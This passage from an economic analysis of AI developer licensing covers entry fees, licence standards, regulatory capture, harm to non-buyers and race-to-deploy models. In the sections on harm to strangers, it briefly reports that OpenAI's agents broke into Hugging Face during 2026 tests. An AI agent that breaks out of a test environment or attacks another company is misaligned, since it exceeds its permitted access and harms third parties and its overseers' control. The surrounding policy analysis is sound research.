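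A standard does worse than exposure if it also excludes some good sellers by mistake. If two of the ten safe developers fail the test, the total gain falls to $720, less than with no rule. In their 2019 draft, Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that a standard reduces total welfare while disclosure increases it. In the abstract of the published version (2022), they say only that the effect depends on the type of regulation.

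The case for applying this model to AI is mixed. A surgeon can treat only so many patients, whereas a safe developer can serve more customers by renting more chips. If safe developers can expand quickly, excluding the others need not raise prices much. But if expansion is limited by a shortage of people who know how to make advanced models safe, a standard would raise those people's pay before it increased their number by much. An analyst should check how quickly licensed developers could take on the customers of developers that would fail the standard.

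A standard with a high fixed cost can also exclude developers that are safer than some it admits. *Do Standards Improve the Quality of Traded Products?* (Disdier, Gaigné and Herghelegiu, 2018) finds that when foreign countries imposed quality standards on imports, productive French firms with medium-quality products exported more, at the expense of less productive firms with better products. The average quality of exported consumer goods still improved. A licence could likewise favour a large, moderately safe developer over a small, very safe one that cannot spread the cost of compliance over many sales.

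### When the licence requires effort instead of results

Regulators often find it easier to check what a seller has done than how good its product is. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treats a licence as a minimum amount of training, and the training makes professionals less tempted to skimp on quality. An AI licence might similarly require a minimum number of hours of outside testing or a permanent security team.

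Suppose a careless service costs $50 to supply and a careful one costs $80, so skimping saves $30. If the interest rate and the yearly chance of discovery are both 10%, the rent condition from the previous section requires a premium over cost equal to that $30 saving. Buyers can therefore trust a service to be careful only if its price is at least $110, and a hospital that values a careful service at $100 does not buy.

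Now suppose a licence requires training that adds $25 to the cost of every service but makes careful work easier, so that skimping saves only $10. A careful service costs $85 to provide, and buyers can trust it at $95. The hospital buys it, which creates $15 of value. But a shop that valued the careless service at $60 would have to pay at least $75, so it stops buying, and $10 of value is lost. The licence is worthwhile if there are more than two hospitals for every three shops.

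No developer would choose this training if buyers could not see it, because its costs would rise while buyers still insisted on $110. If buyers could see it, developers that served hospitals would train without being required to, and a compulsory licence would only deprive shops of the cheap service. Shapiro finds that licensing can raise total surplus when buyers cannot observe training, but makes some people worse off and nobody better off when buyers can observe it.

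He also considers certification, which tells buyers how much training each seller has but lets untrained sellers keep selling. Sellers may then train too much to impress buyers, and the result can be worse than either a licence or no rule, even though certification seems to help the hospital without hurting the shop. Developers that compete to publish the longest list of safety tests could waste money in the same way.

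A developer can meet a minimum effort requirement without being safe. Metzger warns that even if a requirement such as education helps to identify able people, it may not be worth imposing. An analyst should ask whether unsafe developers would find the required work harder than safe ones do. If both could pay a contractor to do it, the requirement adds expense without helping buyers tell them apart.

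A standard that the licensor enforces every year can also protect safety effort after entry, whereas an entry fee barely affects that effort. The developer in the earlier example could save $20 million a year by cutting safety spending, so it needed a rent of $20 million to stay careful. If inspectors force it to keep spending $8 million of that, it can save only $12 million, and the rent it needs falls to the same amount. In the Cournot example, seven developers could then stay careful instead of five. A licence that officials check only once would not have this effect.

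Shapiro also concludes, in his work on reputation premiums, that the best minimum standard generally excludes some products that some buyers want. Complaints from those buyers therefore do not prove that a standard is too strict.

### Places that developers can trade

*Entry restrictions and the determination of quality* (Garcia-Fontes and Hopenhayn, 2000) compares licences that make entry selectively more expensive with caps on the number of firms, where firms bid for places. It studies how demand, costs and buyers' information affect the mix of qualities on sale, so a rule's effect on average quality cannot be predicted only from the number of firms it removes. It also considers what changes when firms can leave and sell their places to others.

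Letting AI developers sell their places in the market could make unsafe ones leave sooner. When news is noisy, an unsafe developer that could sell its place for $84 million would leave as soon as its expected earnings fell below that amount, rather than when they reached zero. But a safe developer that had a run of bad luck might sell too. Under a licence standard, the buyer would have to pass the safety test itself; otherwise, an untested developer could buy its way in.

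### Who existing and proposed AI rules would keep out

Proposals to license AI developers became prominent in 2023. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

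The same senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would stop developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations unless they took part in a government testing programme. Developers would have to take the test but not pass it, so the requirement is closer to Shapiro's minimum effort than to Leland's minimum quality. Neither the framework nor the bill had become law by October 2026.

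The laws governments have passed mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose information, not to obtain permission. Which developers must comply depends on how much computing power they use in training, and sometimes on their revenue.

| Rule | Threshold | Main requirement | Effect on entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (proposal) | Advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Obtain a licence | Blocks developers that fail |
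| Risk Evaluation Act (proposal) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Take part in government testing | Delays large new models |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify regulators, test models, reduce risks | Burdens incumbents and well-funded entrants alike |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | Mainly burdens incumbents |
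| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Main duties above the same two thresholds | Publish safety plans, report incidents, register | Mainly burdens incumbents |

A model above the EU threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can contest this, and regulators can also designate models below the threshold. Revenue does not matter, so a start-up that trains a large enough model has the same duties as an established company. Developers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which favours some incumbents. Once the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses apply, suppliers will have to show that their systems conform before selling them. This is closer to a true licence standard, although in many cases suppliers will carry out the assessment themselves.

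In California, a start-up above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report serious incidents. It is exempt from the heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Among the developers that have these heavier duties, any fixed cost of complying burdens the smallest most.

Computing thresholds exempt companies that enter the market cheaply by adapting an existing model, even though a fee might change safety investment most among these companies. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

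### How exemptions help less safe entrants

Lighter rules for newcomers make it easier for them to compete, but part of the advantage may come from being less safe. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an incumbent and a newcomer that each train a simple statistical model. Each company labels some of its training data with the best-performing answers and the rest with the safest. It aims for the best performance possible without breaching a safety limit, beyond which its reputation suffers. The newcomer has a looser limit because it has fewer users and attracts less scrutiny, and because regulations often focus on models that use more resources.

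The newcomer can then match the incumbent's performance with much less data. A finite amount is enough even if the incumbent's data is unlimited, because more data cannot remove the performance loss caused by the stricter safety limit. With values chosen to resemble language models, the amount the newcomer needs at first grows in proportion to the incumbent's data, then more slowly. Over one range, the newcomer's requirement rises only eightfold when the incumbent's data rises 16-fold, and eventually it stops rising.

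This advantage disappears quickly as the regulator tightens the newcomer's limit. If the incumbent has unlimited data, halving the gap between the two limits multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight at first, and by about 15 when the gap is smaller. A regulator that gradually brought newcomers up to the incumbents' standard would therefore restrict entry most in the last steps.

The model does not estimate whether users benefit, and it uses linear regression instead of a language model. Its result also depends on a conflict between safety and performance. The less they conflict, the more data the newcomer needs. If safety work also makes an AI system more reliable for customers, exempting newcomers would help them less, and they would have less reason to be unsafe.

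A threshold based on the number of users would exempt a small developer as long as its product could harm only a few users. It would not protect people who don't use the product in the same way, because the 2026 break-ins happened during tests and did not depend on how many customers the developer had.

### The capture objection

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns regulation to its own benefit. Established developers have a reason to try this with a licence, because it can keep out competitors. Leland finds that an industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. In the example above, raising the minimum score from 40 to 60 increases sellers' profits by $600 but costs buyers $1,300. Berk and van Binsbergen think trade groups often lobby for high standards because producers benefit from having fewer competitors. Critics suspected Altman's proposal had the same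 motive, because his company was already the market leader. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimate that occupational licensing in the United States causes an average net loss, which gives the concern some support.

Yet incumbents' support for a standard does not show that it harms buyers. When the minimum score in the example rises from zero to 40, sellers' profits increase by $550 and buyers gain $715, so sellers would lobby for that change too. Buyers and sellers disagree only about whether to raise the minimum further. Altman also told the senators that new rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source projects, and the laws in California and New York put most of their burden on large developers. We would expect neither if incumbents had written the rules mainly to keep newcomers out, although incumbents may influence the rules in other ways.

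Capture can also make standards too low. In Leland's model, the industry wants a strict standard because it applies to everyone and reduces supply. California instead requires each large developer to write and follow its own safety framework. A strict framework costs the developer money without keeping anyone else out, so the developer has a reason to write a lenient one. The earlier evidence that leading developers have weakened their safety pledges makes this concern realistic.

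An AI licensor would be especially exposed to capture because many of the people who understand advanced models work for the companies that build them. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework included conflict-of-interest rules for the licensing body's staff. Such rules could stop an official from approving a former employer's model, but they would also shrink the small pool of experts. It might help to offer better pay, require longer breaks between jobs at the licensor and at AI companies, and let outsiders see why the licensor approved or refused each applicant.

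### When buyers leave the licensed market

A licence cannot improve safety if buyers avoid the developers that hold one. They might use a foreign service or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing involvement. A standard makes these alternatives more attractive by raising the price of licensed services.

Suppose 40% of AI use involves unsafe systems, and a licence eliminates all of them from the licensed market. If 30% of use moves to unlicensed systems, 80% of which are unsafe, the unsafe share of all use falls to 24%. If 60% moves, the unsafe share rises to 48%. The licence makes buyers less safe overall once more than half of all use moves. If the unlicensed systems were no worse than the old market was on average, buyers would be at least as safe as before, however much use moved.

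A regulator can reach some foreign suppliers. The EU AI Act, for instance, applies to developers elsewhere that sell in the EU, and they risk losing that revenue if they don't comply. Downloaded models are harder to control because a regulator cannot recall the copies, and nobody may be monitoring how people use them. The regulator could instead require hospitals or public agencies to use licensed systems, or require cloud companies to check the models they host. These rules would cover the uses where mistakes do the most harm, but a small business running a model on its own computers could still ignore them.

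Access to unlicensed systems also has a benefit when the licensor sets the standard too high, because buyers who can switch to them limit how much licensed developers can charge. An analyst should therefore estimate who would switch, and what they would use instead, before recommending that a regulator block that access.

### Signs that a licence protects incumbents

Prices and profits alone are poor evidence of whether a standard is useful or excessive, because both rise in either case. Sales are better evidence, since in the Leland example they rise as long as tightening the standard helps buyers and fall once it begins to hurt them. An AI licence that raises developers' profits while reducing use of their services deserves suspicion, unless it prevents enough harm to justify the reduced use. A fall in sales is less informative if many buyers have moved to unlicensed systems.

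The requirements themselves can also reveal that a standard protects incumbents. A rule that applicants must have operated for five years, or must own their data centres, would exclude newcomers without testing whether their models are safe. A licensor that accepted only incumbents' existing testing methods would also exclude newcomers who could show the same safety in another way. Long exemptions for existing models are another warning sign, particularly if newer models have to meet the standard immediately. An analyst can test a proposed standard on past models. If those that would have failed caused no more harm than those that would have passed, the standard is selecting for something other than safety.

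Once a licence is in use, its enforcement provides further evidence. According to Econlib, licensing agencies usually pursue unlicensed sellers more eagerly than they discipline licensed ones, and act against licence holders more readily for breaking rules that limit competition. Agencies must take some action against unlicensed sellers, or buyers would have no reason to prefer licensed ones, but this action becomes suspicious when the same agency ignores serious failures by licence holders.

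Few revocations may also mean that keeping a licence no longer depends on good work. Berk and van Binsbergen report that only 290 of 931,921 licensed US doctors lost their licences in 2015, although 1% of doctors accounted for 32% of malpractice settlements. They suggest that many claims may reflect difficult procedures rather than incompetence, so the low number does not prove that the boards were protecting bad doctors. For AI, an analyst could compare how a licensor responds to similar incidents at a large developer and a small one. If the small developer loses its licence and the large one receives a warning, the licensor should have to explain the difference.

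## Counting harm to people who are not buyers

Customers have little reason to pay for safety that protects somebody else. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's customers could use its products just as well as before. The analysis so far has assumed that unsafe service hurts the people who buy it, so they pay less to a developer they distrust. If it hurts other people instead, a developer may lose no money by being unsafe.

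### Why a fee stops working

Atkeson and colleagues count only what a service is worth to its buyers, so the following extension of their entry-fee model is not their own result. In their model, buyers pay the average of what safe and unsafe service is worth to them, weighted by the developer's reputation, φ. If the safety investment *C* protects only strangers, both services are worth the same amount, *y*, to a buyer, who pays:

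[φ·y + (1 − φ)·y] × U′(Y) = y × U′(Y).

Reputation no longer affects the payment. Safe and unsafe developers therefore have the same lifetime earnings, however much buyers learn about them:

V_H = V_L = y/(r + δ).

Safe and unsafe developers earn the same, but only safe ones have to recover *C* as well as the fee. So only unsafe developers enter, however high the fee is.

This market can thrive, unlike one with the lemons problem, because the service is good for everyone who pays for it. But better information for buyers does not make it safer, because buyers would not pay safe developers more even if they could see each developer's safety investment.

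The fee still raises prices. Suppose each entrant must sink $100 million into training, *y* is 1, and r + δ is 0.2. The price of output is then $20 million a year, and a fee of $50 million raises it to $30 million. With logarithmic benefits, output falls by a third, but each developer's level of safety stays the same.

A higher rent does not sustain safety effort after entry either, because a developer that harms only non-buyers keeps its rent if its customers don't mind.

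A licence standard can still protect people who are not buyers, because a developer that loses its licence loses its sales whether or not its customers care about those people. The $154 million threshold in the earlier licensing example therefore also applies to safety that protects only non-buyers, provided the licensor tests for it.

The 2026 customer data fit the extended model but are weak evidence for it, because customers might also have stayed after an accident that harmed them.

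### Safety work that protects both groups

Some safety work protects buyers and non-buyers alike. For example, better control over AI agents might stop them both from deleting a customer's records and from attacking another company.

Suppose a developer spends *x* million dollars a year on such control, and the expected harm is 100/*x* million dollars to customers and 300/*x* million to strangers. If customers can judge the risk, they pay less by the amount they expect to lose, so the developer minimises *x* + 100/*x* by spending $10 million. When strangers' losses are included, the total to minimise is *x* + 400/*x*, and the best amount to spend is $20 million. The developer therefore spends half the best amount, even though customers bear only a quarter of the harm.

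Now suppose customers learn too little to judge the risk properly, so the developer spends only $5 million. An entry restriction that restored the full effect of reputation would raise spending to $10 million. Customers' expected losses would fall from $20 million to $10 million, and strangers' losses would fall from $60 million to $30 million. Counting only the customers' gain would miss three-quarters of the benefit. But the restriction could not raise spending above $10 million, because customers would not pay for more.

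Harm to strangers can therefore justify a higher fee than the entry-fee model recommends. In the good-news example, a fee of 0.70*C* left people worse off than no fee, but it raised the safe share of entrants from 50% to 80%. The fee could be worthwhile if that safety also protected enough strangers.

Other safety work, such as keeping a test environment sealed or refusing to help a customer make a biological weapon, protects only strangers. A developer with a limited number of safety engineers may move them from this work to problems that customers notice. A restriction that makes a good reputation more valuable could then make customers safer and strangers less safe. An analyst should therefore ask what a developer's safety budget pays for, as well as how large it is.

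### Customers who care about strangers

Some customers avoid harmful products even when the harm falls on others. *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues, 2023) models buyers who care about their environmental footprint. In the model, firms develop greener products partly to soften price competition, since a firm whose product stands out has less need to match its rivals' prices. The researchers tested this with patents from 7,060 car-industry firms in 25 countries. Firms exposed to more socially minded attitudes innovated more in clean technology, especially where competition was strong.

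This finding is evidence against restricting entry where customers care about strangers, because a restriction would weaken the competition that encourages cleaner products. But AI buyers cannot look up how well a developer seals its test environment the way car buyers can look up a model's fuel use, so the finding may apply only to AI harms that customers can compare before buying.

Concerned customers also affect prices only if there are enough of them. Suppose four of ten equal-sized developers have clean records, and customers who insist on a clean record make up 30% of demand. The four can serve all of those customers and still have spare capacity. They must sell that capacity to customers who don't care about records, so they cannot charge more than the other six. Developers with clean records can charge more only if concerned customers make up more than 40% of demand.

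If only a few customers leave after an accident, the developer has little incentive to invest in safety, even if nobody replaces them. In the bad-news example, an accident ended an unsafe developer's earnings. Suppose instead that an accident harms strangers and permanently costs the developer 10% of its revenue. If all entrants are safe, V_H is 5 and V_L is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 4.75. The quality equation, V_L/V_H = F/(C + F), then requires a fee of 19*C* to make every entrant safe, compared with *C* in the original example. The price of output would be ten times as high.

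The law can also make customers leave. A regulator might forbid a bank to use a supplier that has attacked other companies, or a court might hold a hospital partly liable for harm its supplier caused. Government purchasing can have the same effect. If public agencies provide 20% of a developer's revenue and must stop buying after such an accident, the required fee in the example falls to 9*C*.

### Customers who gain from laxity

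People use AI systems to produce material for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, according to Bengio and colleagues. These customers prefer a developer without safeguards. If they bring in enough revenue, V_L is greater than V_H, and more accurate news about safety increases the harm by helping these customers find the most careless developer.

Safeguards can also cost a developer sales to honest customers. A filter that blocks questions about poisons will sometimes refuse a chemistry teacher, who sees the refusal but not the crimes the filter prevents. If a developer with $500 million a year in sales loses 2% of them to less cautious rivals, it gives up $10 million a year, or $50 million over its expected life if r + δ is 0.2, on top of the cost of the filter. In one actual case, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract over its limits on use.

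Restricting entry could raise or lower this cost. Customers who dislike a safeguard would have fewer alternatives, so fewer would leave, but the developer would lose more profit on each one who did. If the number leaving fell from 1,000 to 500 while the profit on each rose from $2 to $6, keeping the safeguard would cost the developer $3,000 instead of $2,000.

### How selling less can reduce harm

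An entry restriction can reduce harm without making any developer safer, because it raises prices and so reduces use. Fullerton and Metcalf (2002), in *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation*, trace the underlying argument to the economist James Buchanan. Arthur Pigou had proposed taxing each unit of pollution by the damage done by one more unit. Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that this rule needs changing when the polluter is a monopolist. A monopolist produces too little for its customers, which is a reason to increase its output, but its pollution is a reason to reduce it. A government that doesn't know the size of each effect cannot tell whether to tax the monopolist at all.

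By the same reasoning, market power may offset some of the overproduction of a harmful good. *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* studies this effect in the oil market, and *Do Oligopolists Pollute Less?* studies it in electricity.

Suppose the price of an AI service is 10 − *Q*, where *Q* is the amount sold. Each unit costs 2 to supply and causes *e* of harm to people who are not buyers. Competition lowers the price to 2, so developers sell 8 units. Buyers gain 32, developers make no profit, and welfare is 32 − 8*e*.

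A monopolist earns (10 − *Q* − 2) × *Q*, which is highest when it sells 4 units at a price of 6. Buyers gain 8 and the monopolist gains 16, so welfare is 24 − 4*e*. Monopoly is better than competition only if *e* is more than 2.

Most restrictions would leave more than one developer. The best output in the example is 8 − *e*. If *n* developers each choose how much to supply, as in the earlier Cournot model, they sell 8*n*/(*n* + 1) units in total.

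| External harm per unit | Welfare under competition | Welfare under monopoly | Best output | Developers that would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 24 | 8 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 24 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | −16 | 0 | 2 | None; even a monopolist sells too much |

When the harm is 2, competition and monopoly are equally good, but three developers would do better than either, with welfare of 18.

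Selling one fewer unit raises welfare only if the external harm from that unit exceeds the gap between its price and its cost. Under competition price equals cost, so a small cut in output helps even if the harm is slight. Once the price has risen to 6, with cost still at 2, a further cut helps only if the harm is more than 4. If a developer charges $10 for work that costs $4 in computing, the harm would have to exceed $6. Many AI developers may already charge well above the cost of running their models, so a restriction on them needs stronger evidence of harm than the competitive example suggests.

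*Effluent taxation in monopoly markets* discusses a similar comparison for pollution charges, whose effect on welfare depends on how the external cost compares with the monopolist's margin. If the harm in the example is 2 and the government charges a monopolist for all of it, output falls from 4 to 3 and welfare falls from 16 to 13.5. A government that had already restricted entry to limit use could therefore reduce welfare by adding a full charge for the harm.

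### Other costs of reducing output

What happens to the extra profit or revenue also matters. Fullerton and Metcalf study pollution restrictions in an economy that taxes work. Higher prices reduce what wages can buy, which discourages work that the income tax already discourages. If firms keep the profits that scarcity creates, the restriction discourages work further. In the competitive version of their model, this does not happen if the government takes all those profits and uses them to cut the tax on work. They find that, for reasonable parameter values, monopoly power makes a pollution restriction less beneficial.

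This cost can be large enough to reverse a recommendation. Fullerton and Metcalf cite a 1996 calculation by Lans Bovenberg and Lawrence Goulder for carbon emissions that do $25 of damage per ton. They found that the best carbon tax is zero or negative if the government returns the revenue in payments that do not depend on how much people work. The entry-fee model of Atkeson and colleagues also returns the fee to households this way, but it leaves out taxes on work. Using the fee to reduce income tax would probably be better, and a quota that lets developers keep the extra profit would rule that out.

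The loss to buyers depends on which of them buy less. Suppose a developer charges a company $6 and a student $3 for a service that costs $2 to provide. If the company buys one unit less, $4 of value is lost. If the student does, $1 is lost. *Environmental Policy in General Equilibrium under Market Power and Price Discrimination* (2025) finds conditions in the energy sector under which shifts between customers paying different prices offset part of the loss from lower output. AI developers also charge customers different prices, so an analyst should estimate whose use would fall.

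### When harm does not follow sales

In the example above, halving sales halves the harm. But a single release might cause all the harm, for instance if criminals download a model once and copy it. If that harm is *H*, welfare is 32 − *H* under competition and 24 − *H* under monopoly, so monopoly is worse however large *H* is. A restriction could then help only by preventing or delaying the release.

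Higher prices may also deter harmless users rather than harmful ones. Suppose one of the eight units sold under competition goes to a fraudster who would pay $9 for it. Raising the price from $2 to $6 halves total sales but does not stop the fraud. If the buyer were instead a spammer who valued the unit at only $3, the higher price would stop the spam. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on the frequency and severity of such misuse remain limited, so any estimate of *e* will be rough.

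In other cases, harm depends on how many developers there are. Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, give the example of a steel furnace that pollutes when it starts up, however much steel it goes on to make. In their model of a competitive industry, a tax on each unit changes the number of firms in the long run but not the size of each one. The government therefore also needs a fixed charge per firm. If a firm that sells *q* units does damage of d(q), and this does not depend on other firms, the best charge is:

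F = d(q) − q × d′(q),

where d′(q) is the damage from selling one more unit.

This formula gives a reason for an entry fee even when buyers learn nothing about safety. Suppose each developer's tests have a 2% chance a year of doing $500 million of damage to strangers, and each unit it sells does a further *e* of damage. Then d(q) is $10 million + *e* × *q*, and the best policy is a tax of *e* per unit plus a charge of $10 million a year. If r + δ is 0.2, the annual charge is equivalent to a single entry fee of $50 million. The fee would keep out developers whose contribution is worth less than the risk they add, but it would not make the others safer, because the damage at each level of output is fixed in Carlton and Loury's model.

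The formula can also produce a subsidy. One model used by most hospitals could fail in all of them at once, so harm may grow faster than a developer's sales. If damage is the square of sales, ten developers selling 10 units each do damage of 1,000, while five selling 20 units each do damage of 2,000. An entry restriction that cut the number of developers from ten to five would then double the harm, even if total sales stayed the same. Here, Carlton and Loury's formula would provide the subsidy by exempting half of each firm's output from the tax, which encourages smaller firms.

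### When a fee increases harm

An entry fee that increases output may also increase harm to people who are not buyers. In the earlier bad-news example, a fee of 0.84*C* more than doubled useful output. If the services also cause harm that buyers ignore, and people who misuse AI benefit from better service as much as honest customers do, that harm might also more than double.

The harm might instead depend on the total amount of service, whether safe or unsafe for buyers. With logarithmic benefits, that amount falls by about 20%, because safe developers replace unsafe ones whose work was reducing useful output. But if each 1% fall in price raised demand by 2% instead of 1%, it would rise by about 80%, so a fee that protects buyers could leave other people worse off.

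### Predictions for four cases

The table shows the predicted effect of a flat entry fee, assuming each unit of service does the same harm to people who are not buyers. A licence standard could improve safety in all four cases if the licensor could test for the relevant harm.

| Who bears the harm | Whether news is informative | Effect on safety | Effect on output | Effect on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
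| Buyers | Yes | More entrants invest | Can rise under bad news; falls under good news | Rises if the fee is not too high |
| Buyers | No | None | None if the lemons problem has already shut the market; otherwise falls | None or negative |
| Strangers | Yes | None, unless enough customers avoid harmful developers | Falls if safety does not change | Rises only if the harm from each unit lost exceeds the gap between its price and cost |
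| Strangers | No | None, even if customers care | Falls | Rises only if the harm from each unit lost exceeds the gap between its price and cost |

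## Allowing for a race to deploy first

A developer whose customers value safety may still release a system too early because it expects a rival to release one first. Testing takes time, and the first developer to release may win customers that later developers cannot attract. Some accidents would also hurt every developer, whoever caused them, so a careful developer has less reason to delay.

Economists modelled races for patents in the 1970s and 1980s, but the winner of a patent race is not in danger. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race, in which teams give up safety for speed and only the winner's choice determines whether there is a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a version in which firms differ in ability. A firm that cuts safety improves its chance of winning, and its rivals then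 cut safety too. How much they cut depends partly on how much each firm would mind a rival's victory compared with a disaster. Recent models also examine when developers deploy and how many take part.

### When a single developer should deploy

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) starts with a developer that has no rivals. Its system is unsafe with probability λ (in this section λ is not an accident rate). The developer can deploy now, or test for one period and then decide whether to deploy. The test detects an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one. If the developer deploys an unsafe system, it causes a catastrophe in the same period and the developer withdraws it, so the harm occurs only once.

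Let the profit from a safe system be 1 in each period. A catastrophe does total harm *D*, of which the developer pays *L* in liability. If both periods count equally, the developer expects to earn:

deploying now: 2(1 − λ) − λL

testing first: (1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L.

Testing costs the developer a period of profit but avoids liability for the unsafe systems that the test detects. The developer therefore deploys now if deploying is profitable and 1 − λ is greater than βλL.

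Society also counts what buyers gain. If buyers gain *G* for every 1 of profit, immediate deployment is best for society when (1 + G)(1 − λ) is greater than βλD. The developer and society then choose the same timing if

L = D/(1 + G).

For example, suppose a safe system earns its developer $100 million a period and gives buyers another $200 million in benefits, while a catastrophe does $1.5 billion of harm. The developer receives a third of the total benefit, so it should pay a third of the harm, or $500 million. With a perfect test, it would then deploy immediately only if its system had less than a 17% chance of being unsafe, which is the best threshold for society. If it paid only $200 million, the threshold would rise to 33%. If it paid the full $1.5 billion, the threshold would fall to 6%, and the developer would sometimes delay a system that people would be better off having now.

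A test that detects fewer than half of unsafe systems does not affect the developer's decision. The developer either deploys immediately or never deploys, because a period of real use would teach it much more than the test. Deploying early to learn whether the system is safe has this advantage only if the developer can withdraw the system and withdrawal would stop the harm.

In this model, developers can invest in safety only by delaying release. Choi and colleagues leave safety spending to later research, so their results apply to when a developer releases a system but not to how much it spends on making the system safer.

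### How two developers race when both would gain by waiting

Now suppose there are two developers. When both are selling, they normally split the market equally, along with its profits and liabilities. But if one deploys a safe system first and the other follows a period later, the first keeps a share *k* of the market, which is more than half. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to several causes, including data from early users and the cost of switching suppliers.

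The two systems may also have the same flaws, since developers use similar methods. The correlation ρ between their risks ranges from 0, when they are independent, to 1, when both systems are safe or both are unsafe.

This example uses the earlier amounts and the $500 million liability. Suppose each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, testing is perfect, *k* is 80% and ρ is 0.5. The probability is then 72% that both systems are safe, 8% that only the first is safe, 8% that only the second is safe, and 12% that neither is safe.

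If both developers wait, each has a 72% chance of sharing the market and earning $50 million, and an 8% chance of having it to itself and earning $100 million, so its expected profit is $44 million. The table gives the other cases.

| Choice in the first period | Developer A's expected profit ($m) | Developer B's expected profit ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Both test and wait | 44 | 44 |
| A deploys, B waits | 45.6 | 22.4 |
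| Both deploy | 34 | 34 |

A earns more by deploying immediately, whatever B does. It earns $45.6 million instead of $44 million if B waits, and $34 million instead of $22.4 million if B deploys. The same is true of B, so both deploy and each earns $10 million less than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It occurs even though both developers have a perfect test available and the same liability would have made a single developer wait. Liability in this example would have to exceed $616 million to make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did.

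The result depends heavily on how much of the market the first developer to deploy would keep. If it kept less than 64%, both developers would wait. Between 64% and 78%, each would deploy only if it expected the other to, so both could deploy or both could wait. Choi and colleagues attribute the bad outcome in this range, where both deploy, to the fear of missing out. Deploying alongside a rival is less risky than deploying alone because each developer then bears only half the expected liability.

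Similar technology makes the race more likely. It raises the chance that both systems are safe, so a developer is more likely to face a rival in the second period and gains more from arriving first. If the risks in the example were independent, the first developer would have to keep more than 81% of the market, rather than 78%, for deploying to be the better choice whatever its rival did.

A valuable reputation can make the race worse. Choi and colleagues point out that the first mover's advantage may include a premium for proven safety, because a system that has survived real use is more trustworthy than an untried one. In the fee model of Atkeson and colleagues, such rewards encourage safety investment. In a race, they may also encourage a developer to deploy before it has finished testing so that it can start building its record sooner.

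### When developers wait too long for each other

Developers can also be too cautious. If two systems have the same flaws, each developer would like the other to deploy first and reveal whether the technology is safe.

In a modified example, the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, each developer's test detects 85% of unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps only 55% of the market. If both developers wait, each expects to earn about $26 million. If only one deploys immediately, it earns $24 million, while its rival learns from the experience and earns $36 million. If both deploy immediately, each earns $30 million. Neither wants to go first, so both wait, although their joint profit would rise from $52 million to $60 million if either or both deployed immediately. Society would gain about $23 million from early deployment.

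Choi and colleagues map these outcomes for a case in which liability equals one period's profit and both periods count equally. If a first mover keeps 80% of the market, races can occur when the chance that a system is unsafe is between 50% and about 62%. Between 62% and 73%, the typical problem is that developers wait too long. Above 73%, nobody deploys early, and waiting is also best for the developers jointly. These probabilities are high because liability is very low in this case, and they are not estimates for real systems. The map leaves out races driven only by the fear of missing out, which can also occur at some of the higher risks.

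The second problem matters less when a catastrophe would be very large. Choi and colleagues find that waiting is then best for society unless later periods count for much more than the first. A regulator concerned about extreme harm should therefore worry more about early deployment than excessive caution.

### Why more developers may spend less on safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Devoting more to speed improves its chance of being first, while devoting more to safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed and less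 to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to disaster.

They also find that once the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms' expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway.

For example, suppose the first firm to reach AGI wins $100 billion, but there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs every firm $100 billion and leaves no prize. With *N* equal firms, each expects to gain 80/*N* − 20 billion dollars when AGI arrives. That is $6.7 billion with three firms, nothing with four, and −$4 billion with five. Even so, none of the five firms wants to quit, because the others would carry on and a firm that left would still expect to lose $20 billion, with no chance of the prize. In a full model, the critical number would also depend on how much more risk firms take when there are more of them.

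*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar range of conditions, which it calls the "suicide region", where competitive pressure forces firms to deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster changes sign at the critical number. A possible reason can be seen in a simpler model than theirs, where the risk depends only on the share of its resources that each firm spends on safety. Extra resources then affect the risk only if they lead firms to change that share.

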